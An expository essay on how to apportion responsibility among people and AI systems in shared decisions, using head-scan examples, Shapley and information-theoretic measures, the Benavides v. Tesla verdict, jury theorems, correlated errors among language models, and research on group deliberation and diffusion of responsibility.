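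In the man's case, the first correction removes all the harm, because one flag is enough to stop the drug. Each reader goes first in one of the two orders, so each has a share of 1/2. In the woman's case, the first correction removes none of the harm, because the other reader's flag still triggers the treatment, and the second removes all of it. Each reader goes second in one of the two orders, so each again has a share of 1/2. Any method that treats interchangeable parties equally and divides the whole harm between them must give these shares, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, it cannot distinguish the two cases.

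For n parties the formula is

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S is any group that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the harm that would have disappeared if the members of S had acted well while everyone else acted as they did. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shares become unequal when the parties' positions differ. Suppose the stroke physician could have refused to treat the woman despite the two flags. The three parties can now correct their mistakes in six orders. In four of them, the physician goes first or second, and the physician's correction removes the harm. In the other two, the physician goes last, and the second reader's correction has already removed it. The physician's share is therefore 2/3, and each reader's is 1/6.

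| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers miss the man's bleed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Both readers wrongly flag the woman's scan | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| The same, counting the physician | Physician 1, readers 1/2 each | Physician 2/3, readers 1/6 each |
| Three radiologists wrongly vote 2–1 | 1 for each of the two, 0 for the third | 1/2 for each of the two, 0 for the third |
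| Three radiologists wrongly vote 3–0 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

The Shapley value gives a share of 1 to a person who decides an election alone and 1/100 to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 result, whereas the degree of responsibility does not distinguish between them. But the shares also depend on which parties the investigator counts. If the investigator also counts the physician in the man's case, each reader's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though neither reader acted differently.

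### Blame in a chain of decisions

A hospital probably cares more about a whole year of scans than about a single scan, and early choices affect later ones. For example, a rejector that defers too many scans in the evening may leave the radiologist tired by midnight. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) extends the Shapley value to such cases. The total blame to divide is the gap between the best result the agents could have achieved together and the expected result of their actual behaviour. For each group of agents S, v(S) is how much the result would improve if the group switched to its best behaviour while the others behaved as before.

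By a known theorem, restated for this setting, the Shapley value is the only method under which the blame adds up to the whole gap, interchangeable agents receive equal blame, and an agent's blame depends only on what it would add to each group and never falls when those additions grow. A simpler method blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. For the head scans, it would blame each reader for all of the harm to the man and neither reader for any of the harm to the woman. The Banzhaf index, a close relative of the Shapley value, gives every group equal weight and can also assign too much blame. If three radiologists unanimously vote for a wrong answer, it assigns each of them half the harm, for a total of one and a half times the harm.

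Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame for behaving in a way that produces a better result. This flaw matters if anyone's pay or reputation depends on the measure.

In an invented example, a radiologist can either ask a neuroradiologist for a second reading or sign a cautious report at once. A second reading is worth 10 points to the patient, the cautious report is worth 2, and an unanswered request is worth 0. The neuroradiologist is not answering. If the radiologist asks anyway, the patient gets 0 and the shortfall is 10. The radiologist acting alone could have gained 2 points and the neuroradiologist 10, so their Shapley shares of the shortfall are 1 and 9. If the radiologist signs the cautious report instead, the patient gets 2 and the shortfall is 8. Neither could then improve the result alone, because a second reading requires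 both a request and an answer, so each one's share is 4. The radiologist's share of the blame is therefore four times as large after signing the report, even though signing was better for the patient.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose another method that avoids this fault and never assigns too much blame, but it leaves some of the shortfall unassigned. They also argue that an agent should not receive extra blame merely because the investigator is unsure how the agents behaved. That rule would be sensible for a hospital whose records show what the radiologist signed but not how long they looked at the images.

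### How much the human adds

When the model advises and the radiologist signs, the hospital may want to know how much the radiologist contributes over many scans. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to measure this. It divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which a human, a machine or both may perform. Every variable in the system can carry information about the others. The human's responsibility then depends on how much of the outcome the automation leaves undetermined.

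A simple version for the head scans uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a report says "bleed" with probability p, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Let Z be the radiologist's signed report and A the AI output. The human's share is H(Z | A) / H(Z), the fraction of the uncertainty about the report that remains once the AI output is known. If the radiologist always signs the AI output unchanged, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0.

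Suppose the AI flags 100 of 1,000 scans. The radiologist reports a bleed on 95 of those and on 5 of the other 900. In total the radiologist reports 100 bleeds, so H(Z) is about 0.47 bits. About 0.07 bits remain given the AI's output, so the radiologist's share is about 16%.

This is a useful warning sign, but it can mislead, as a count of overrides can, because competent readers mostly agree anyway. A radiologist who never opened the AI output, and reported a bleed on 80 of the flagged scans and 20 of the others, would have a share of only about 45%. One who tossed a coin for each scan would have a share of 100%, so we can't tell from a high share whether the human's contribution helps.

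The measure also describes a pattern of work across many reports, so it can support a claim that the radiologist usually had little effect on them, but it cannot show whether the radiologist could have found the man's bleed. Nor does the number need to match how responsible the radiologist feels, since someone whose name is on all 1,000 reports may feel fully responsible for each, regardless of the entropy.

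### How courts make shares

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. Each party may have to pay only its own percentage of the damages. If the injured person was partly at fault, their award shrinks and may disappear.

Under joint and several liability, by contrast, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one liable party. Suppose a jury puts the man's loss at $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the developer, which has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the man receives $700,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the full $1 million from the hospital, which is left with a worthless claim against the developer. The percentages of fault are the same under both rules, but the rules differ in who bears the loss when a party can't pay.

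Chockler and Halpern recognise that their degrees of responsibility fit badly with legal liability. If two people's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it, each thrower's degree of responsibility is 1/2. But if one thrower has no money, American law may let the owner collect all $100 from the other. They also cite a legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

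### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a Miami jury had to divide fault for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the system, Autopilot, engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

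McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The plaintiffs pointed out that the car did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists these missing features in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla. It replies that they were not standard in 2019 and that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator.

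The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, came to about $129 million. Tesla owes its 33% share, $42.57 million, of which $19.5 million goes to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. It could not award them against McGee because he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

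Who was suing also mattered, because the same division of fault could cost Tesla many millions of dollars or nothing. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person killed was the driver. If McGee had been the injured party and had sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

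Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have taken Tesla's side, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the latest entry is the Chamber's own brief of 9 July.

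One of the disputes on appeal is whether Tesla's 33% share of the fault should lower the cap on punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the cap should be three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, or $127.7 million. The plaintiffs want to use the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the cap at $387 million and leave the $200 million punitive award intact. The foundation objects that this would punish Tesla for the driver's share of the fault.

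### Why the numbers disagree

Suppose the plaintiffs are right that the missing features would have prevented the crash. An attentive driver would also have prevented it. McGee and Tesla then each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2. Neither formula gives 67% and 33%, because neither measures how badly anyone behaved. The jury could take into account that McGee was speeding and looking for his phone.

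The degree of responsibility is the most useful measure for finding where one change would have prevented the harm. The Shapley value suits dividing a bill in full, and the entropy measure can help a hospital check whether its radiologists still affect the reports they sign. It would be a mistake to use a figure from one of these measures for another's purpose, for instance by charging a radiologist 16% of the damages because the radiologist's share of the information was 16%.

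All the causal measures also need a standard of comparison. The Shapley calculation for the man assumed that the radiologist could have found the bleed by acting well. But if acting well means reading as a competent radiologist would, and a competent radiologist would also have missed a five-millimetre bleed, then acting well would not have prevented any of the harm. The radiologist's share falls from 1/2 to 0 and the AI system's rises to 1. Tesla's defenders argue in much the same way when they compare the Model S with other cars of 2019 rather than with a car that had every feature the plaintiffs wanted. The fair comparison depends on what people may demand of a radiologist or a carmaker, and somebody must decide that before the calculation starts.

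Even with the right standard, a causal share does not measure blame. The physician who treated the woman has the largest share in the table, 2/3, but two readers had separately reported a bleed and the physician had no reason to doubt them. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, which seem necessary for moral judgement. Their degree of blame also accounts for what the person knew, but it would still give the physician a positive score for even a small chance that both readers were wrong.

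The damages in *Benavides* kept the two ideas partly separate. The plaintiffs sued under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault did not by itself establish that it had behaved badly. For punitive damages, however, the judge told jurors to weigh Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its financial resources, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Although Tesla had the smaller share of the fault, its punitive damages were more than four times its share of the compensation.

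## Why committees reach different decisions from their members

A jury set the percentages in *Benavides*, and a jury can settle on a figure that no juror would have chosen alone. The same is true of a committee that reads a head scan. Its prediction depends on its members' accuracy, but also on how it takes the vote, what the members tell each other and what each could lose by dissenting.

### Three readers and a majority

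Suppose three radiologists read the 68-year-old man's scan separately, and the hospital reports whatever at least two of them conclude. Each reads 80% of scans correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³, or 51.2%, of scans, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The committee is right on 89.6% of scans, compared with 80% for each member. If each member's accuracy is p, the committee's accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

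The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. It applies to a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If voters are independent and each has the same probability of being correct, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. Under these conditions, five readers who are each right 80% of the time reach 94.2% accuracy by majority vote, and eleven reach 98.8%.

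If each reader is right only 40% of the time, the same formula gives 35.2%, so the committee is right less often than a single reader. Even radiologists who are right on 80% of all scans may be right on only 40% of those with a very small, deep bleed. A majority vote would then help most patients but harm the man. If the three always make the same mistakes, the committee is right on 80% of scans, as often as one reader.

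The 89.6% average also combines votes that differ greatly in reliability. If a bleed and no bleed were equally likely beforehand, a 3–0 vote is right 98.5% of the time. A 2–1 vote is right only 80% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel, leaving one. A stroke physician who receives a committee's "no bleed" should therefore want to know the count. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show the same effect in larger panels. The majority of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time is correct 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. Some dissent is normal even in excellent panels. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases.

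### When every reader has seen the same output

Members' votes may not be independent even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that voters often share, such as the same evidence, the same methods and the same noisy room. Three radiologists look at the same images, so a blurred scan can mislead all of them. If each has also seen the AI output, they share another possible cause of error.

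Suppose the model is right on 90% of scans. Each radiologist who has seen its output is right 85% of the time when the model is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong, so each is still right on 80% of scans overall. Assume that, apart from the model's influence, their errors are unrelated.

| Who decides | Model right | Model wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 85% | 35% | 80% |
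| Majority of three | 93.9% | 28.2% | 87.4% |
| Majority of a very large committee | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |

Three readers here do slightly worse than three independent readers, but a very large committee does much worse than expected from Condorcet's theorem, because it reproduces the model's answers, including the wrong ones. On scans the model gets wrong, adding readers makes the committee less likely to reach the correct reading.

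Real readers show this pattern. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians read 750 images with and without a program from Sonio, which employs several of the researchers. The physicians found 88.5% of abnormalities with the program and 54.2% without it. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. But when the program missed an abnormality, they followed it 70% of the time. If three such readers voted, and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would correct about 22% of the program's misses, fewer than the 30% that a single reader corrects.

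Groups can still disagree with a model. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones, and agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. At least five radiologists contradicted the program in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. When a majority disagrees with a model that influences all its members, that is strong evidence that the model is wrong, but such majorities become rarer as the model's influence grows.

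One way to keep the readings separate is to hide the AI's output from the human readers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a procedure that does this, using existing judgements from ten datasets, including skin lesions and colonoscopies. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without having seen the AI's answer. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three but needs the third vote in only 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice.

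The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tie-breaker rejected that answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The procedure would not have helped the man with the five-millimetre bleed, because his radiologist and the AI system both answered "no bleed", so no second radiologist would have looked at the scan.

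### Panels of similar models

A hospital might replace the extra radiologists with extra models, which cost less and answer in seconds. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they often make the same ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

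Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent models, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Some of these sentences are ambiguous enough to divide people too, but differences in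 difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between 72% and 94%.

The problem persists in newer work and in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

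Models don't always fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), at least one model correctly answered each of 130 hard science questions, although every model failed on 5% of a set of mathematics problems. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), combining five models generally matched or beat the best of them, but adding physicians helped more reliably. Physicians were less accurate than most of the models, but when a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. A hospital with one model and money for another reader would probably gain more from a person who hasn't seen the model's output than from a second model, unless the hospital has measured how the two models' errors overlap.

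### Choosing what to vote on

A committee's answer can depend on which question it votes on, even when its members are accurate and independent. Suppose three clinicians must decide whether to remove a tumour. They agree that surgery is right only if the tumour is operable and the patient is fit enough to survive the operation.

| | Is the tumour operable? | Is the patient fit? | Should we operate? |
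|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oncologist | Yes | No | No |
| Anaesthetist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each premise and then draws the conclusion, it approves surgery, because two members think the tumour is operable and two think the patient is fit. If it votes directly on surgery, it rejects it by two to one. No member has reasoned badly or changed their mind between the votes.

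The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1993 using the example of three judges deciding a breach-of-contract claim, which Mongin's lecture slides present in the same form. Philosophers now call the problem the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved that it extends beyond this example. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight, and settles every proposition in the same way from the members' votes on it. A committee has to give up one of these demands. If it votes on the premises, for instance, it ignores what members think about surgery itself.

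Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each clinician is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. If the patient should have surgery, voting on the premises gives the right answer 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 70%. If the tumour is operable but the patient is unfit, voting on the premises leads to a wrong operation about 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 7%. A committee that fears needless surgery more than missed surgery therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion. It should choose the procedure before it knows the members' views, so that the chair can't use that choice to determine the result.

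### What members say to each other

Discussion usually makes a group more extreme in the direction its members already favoured, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In *Group-Induced Polarization in Simulated Juries*, Myers and Kaplan (1976) gave mock jurors traffic cases, some with strong evidence of guilt and others with weak evidence. Discussion made the jurors surer of innocence and more lenient in the weak cases, and surer of guilt and harsher in the strong ones. One common explanation is that when members lean towards guilt, most of the new arguments they hear are for guilt. Another is that people like to hold the view their group approves of at least as strongly as the other members do.

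A group is sometimes right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose a bleed and no bleed are equally likely at first, and three radiologists each have separate evidence that makes "no bleed" 70% likely. Together, their evidence makes it 93% likely, so they should become more confident when they share it. But if all three got their 70% from the same AI output, the right figure is still 70%. Hearing two colleagues repeat it adds no evidence, though it may well feel like confirmation.

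Groups are also poor at using what only one member knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had the most good qualities. When every student read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, although the four together had all of them. Only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate, and they mostly discussed the facts they all had instead of pooling what each member knew.

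Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already knows, partly because more people can bring them up. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson and colleagues (1998) showed each member of three-person medical teams a slightly different video of the same patient. Facts that all three had seen came up earlier and more often. In the stroke example, the group might neglect the faint bright spot that only one radiologist noticed, but would almost certainly mention the AI output, which everyone has seen.

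Discussion can nevertheless improve accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which more than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups had not talked to each other, so their answers stayed partly independent. A hospital could do something similar by having each radiologist write down a finding, with its location on the scan, before the discussion starts, so that the radiologist who saw the bright spot would have to mention it.

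### Voting as if yours were the deciding vote

Condorcet assumed that people vote for what they believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that under a unanimity rule, even members who all want the right answer may have a reason to vote against what they believe.

Suppose the hospital reports "no bleed" only if all three radiologists vote for it, hoping to make missed bleeds rare. Each is right 80% of the time, half the scans contain a bleed, and the radiologists consider both kinds of error equally bad. One of them thinks she sees a bleed. Her vote matters only if both colleagues vote "no bleed", since otherwise the report will be "bleed" whatever she does. In that case, if both colleagues are voting honestly, there are two readings against her one and "no bleed" is 80% likely, so she should vote "no bleed" despite what she saw.

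But if everyone reasoned this way, the votes would carry no information and she should trust her own reading. In the stable outcome for this example, a radiologist who sees a bleed votes "no bleed" two times in seven. The chance that the committee misses a bleed is then (3/7)³, or 7.9%, compared with 0.8% if everyone voted honestly. Adding readers raises the chance of a miss, to about 14% for a committee of twelve, while twelve honest readers deciding by majority would miss fewer than 1% of bleeds.

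Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Each student privately saw one ball from a jar, which indicated the right verdict 70% of the time, and then voted as part of a jury. Under unanimity, the theory predicted that students whose ball indicated innocence would vote to convict 31% of the time in juries of three and 65% of the time in juries of six. The actual rates were 36% and 48%, so people do vote strategically, but less than the theory predicts in larger groups. As the jury grows from three to six, the chance of convicting an innocent person would rise from 14% to 19% at the predicted rates, but it falls from 17% to 7% at the observed rates. When the students could take a trial vote first, most revealed their information, so a committee that talks before it votes may avoid much of the problem.

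Members may also care about how they look. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, argue that well-informed people tend to agree, so experts who want to appear well informed have a reason to hide their disagreements. The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence, because in 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found more conformity, but concluded that better preparation by newer members probably outweighed it.

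Investigators of a missed bleed need to know how each radiologist voted, but a junior radiologist who knows the record will show a lone dissent may decide to agree with the others. If members recorded their first readings before they knew anyone else's, investigators would have the information they need and junior radiologists would feel less pressure to agree.

### Committees against individuals in the laboratory

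Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve left him thinking that committees were slow. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested this in a well-known experiment, *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, in which students played the same games alone and in groups of five.

In one game, a computerised urn began with equal numbers of red and blue balls, and at some point changed to 70% of one colour. Players drew balls until they were ready to guess which colour had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost a point for each draw between the change and their guess, whether they guessed too late or too early. In the other game, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and had to notice a lasting shock among random fluctuations. Twenty groups played each game.

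| | Urn, alone | Urn, group | Interest rates, alone | Interest rates, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Right colour or direction | 84.3% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Average delay | 6.40 draws | 6.60 draws | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |

Groups scored about 3.5% higher than individuals in both games, and the differences in delay were too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the groups' advantage in the urn game came from learning, since the gap in correct guesses fell from 5 percentage points to 2.9 when Blinder and Morgan left out the early rounds. They measured delay by how much information a group needed, not how many minutes it took, and were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. That extra time would matter more in treating a stroke patient than in running a central bank.

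Under Condorcet's formula, five independent voters who are each right 84.3% of the time would produce a correct majority 97% of the time. The groups in the urn game gained less and were right 89.3% of the time, most likely because all five members watched the same draws, so an unlucky run of balls misled everyone at once.

Groups guessed the right colour 89.2% of the time in the half of rounds that required a majority and 89.5% in the half that required unanimity. Once three or four members agreed, the others usually went along immediately. This suggests that a formal voting rule matters less when members sit together and see the same evidence. It doesn't refute Feddersen and Pesendorfer, whose jurors each hold private information and can't talk.

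Blinder and Morgan also tried to predict each group's results from those of its average, median and best members, but none of these worked well. *Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment at the London School of Economics, attributes some of the groups' advantage to majority voting and a significant further part to sharing information and seeing how others voted. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan later found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. A hospital should therefore hesitate to judge a committee by its members' records, and should measure the committee's own predictions instead.

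### A result that most members rejected

Suppose the three clinicians vote on the premises, the surgeon operates, and the patient dies because he was not fit for the operation. Two of the three had thought surgery was wrong, but any one of them could have prevented it by changing one vote. The surgery depended on 2–1 votes about the tumour and the patient's fitness, and each clinician was in at least one of those majorities.

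The oncologist has a good excuse, because she was right about the patient's fitness and could have stopped the operation only by calling the tumour inoperable, which she didn't believe. The anaesthetist was wrong about fitness but opposed the operation. The surgeon was also wrong about fitness, but he may have judged it as carefully as anyone could, and a colleague agreed with him. If all three did their part properly, blaming any of them for the death seems unfair.

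Pettit (2007), in *Responsibility Incorporated*, argues that the group itself can be responsible in such cases. He sets three conditions for any agent to be responsible: it faces a significant choice, it can recognise the relative value of the options, and it can choose on that basis. An organised group can meet all three through its procedures for forming and revising judgements. Its members may have excuses that the group lacks, such as having voted against surgery, as the oncologist did. One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sailed from Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to convict of manslaughter.

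Pettit's conditions fit the hospital better than the committee. Three clinicians who meet once, vote and leave have no established way to notice that their conclusion contradicts what most of them think. A committee that met every week, reviewed its past decisions and could reopen a case would come closer to meeting the conditions. The hospital can do all of this, and it also chose the voting rule.

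Other philosophers doubt that the individuals bear so little responsibility. A responsibility void is an outcome that people's combined actions produce but for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Pettit and others are too quick to find such voids, because they rely on examples without first analysing what responsibility requires. The oncologist contributed to the operation, and she knew how the committee would use her vote. If she could have objected to the committee's procedure and didn't, she bears some responsibility, though much less than if she had wanted the operation.

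Braham and van Hees also show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, in a large class of situations, a non-dictatorial procedure can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the surgery case, for example, the surgeon and the oncologist are responsible for the finding that the tumour was operable, and the surgeon and the anaesthetist for the finding that the patient was fit. The patient's family may learn who was responsible for each finding and still discover that only one person supported the operation. Letting the surgeon decide alone would end the fragmentation but lose the benefit of the other two opinions.

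A void can be partial. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible case in which several individuals were responsible, but their combined responsibility seemed too small for the harm. The same could be true of the three clinicians if each had been slightly careless.

The most practical objection to blaming the group is that its members escape blame. A manager who expects trouble could send every risky decision to a committee, and then the committee would be at fault but no individual would suffer for it. A fine on the hospital might even reduce the care its other patients receive. Some philosophers reject group blame altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces their view to the belief that facts about individuals can, at least in principle, explain everything a group does. On that view, an inquiry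 into the surgery should look for the person who adopted the voting rule.

Pettit replies that members are still to blame for what they did wrong themselves, even when the group is also blamed. He also thinks that refusing to blame groups would create a worse incentive, because people could organise their work so that harm was never any one person's fault. His reply is persuasive if someone examines the conduct of both the group and its members. An inquiry that records only "the committee decided" lets the members escape blame, whatever its theory of responsibility. To examine the members too, it needs to record how each clinician voted on each question, the reasons they gave, and who decided that the committee would vote on the premises.

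## How sharing a decision changes the way people act

If an inquiry will record only that "the committee decided", each member has less to fear from a mistake. Knowing this before they vote can change how carefully members work, even when the evidence and the voting rule stay the same. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility when people feel less responsible for a decision because they share it with others.

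### Company as protection

People often set up a committee because they expect it to be more accurate than one person, but they may also want protection if the decision turns out badly. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) tested their earlier proposal that sharing a decision reduces regret as well as blame and punishment, because people regret a bad result more when they feel responsible for it. One of their examples is a doctor who has recorded that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis. If the diagnosis turns out to be wrong, she can defend herself better against both regret and a malpractice claim, even if her colleagues added nothing to it.

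The experiment ran online, first with 125 people and then with 496. In each of 48 rounds, participants chose whether to play alone or to vote in a group of five, where the majority decided. They then chose between two lotteries and saw the results of both, so they knew what the other lottery would have given them.

The worse the result participants got when choosing alone, the more likely they were to join a group for the next round. When they voted in a group, they gave less weight to the regret they might feel later and to each lottery's expected value, which is its average payoff given the odds. Sharing the choice therefore seems to have made people less careful as well as less fearful. El Zein and Bahrami mention that some may have joined a group to save effort.

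The protection also helped with the next choice. A bad result made that choice worse if the participant had been playing alone, but not if they had voted with the majority. However, El Zein and Bahrami suggest the same result could also mean that people learn less from a failure they share.

Some of the switching may have been a habit of changing whatever had just failed, because participants also tended to leave a group after a bad result. But the size of the loss mattered only to those who had played alone, which fits the protection explanation better. About half of the participants almost always made the same choice, whatever happened. The other group "members" were recorded votes from earlier participants, and the researchers inferred regret from choices without asking anyone how they felt.

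Whether a group protects its members from punishment may depend on what they did. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, people punished accidental harm less when a group had caused it, but they punished a failed attempt to do harm just as severely whether a group or one person had made it. A missed bleed is much more like an accident, so a committee that misses one can probably expect some leniency.

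### When one choice seems to make no difference

People who doubt that their own choice will decide the outcome have an excuse for choosing badly. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how much people use that excuse. They offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy mouse be gassed. Of the 124 who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 were in groups of eight, whose members decided at the same time, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who chose the money received it, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. The laboratory that bred the mice had no use for them and would have killed them all without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

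Falk and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Let the value of €10 to a participant be 1, let c be the moral cost of the deaths on the same scale, and let p be the participant's estimate of the chance that all seven others will refuse. Refusing costs 1 and prevents the deaths with probability p, so someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

c ≤ 1 / p.

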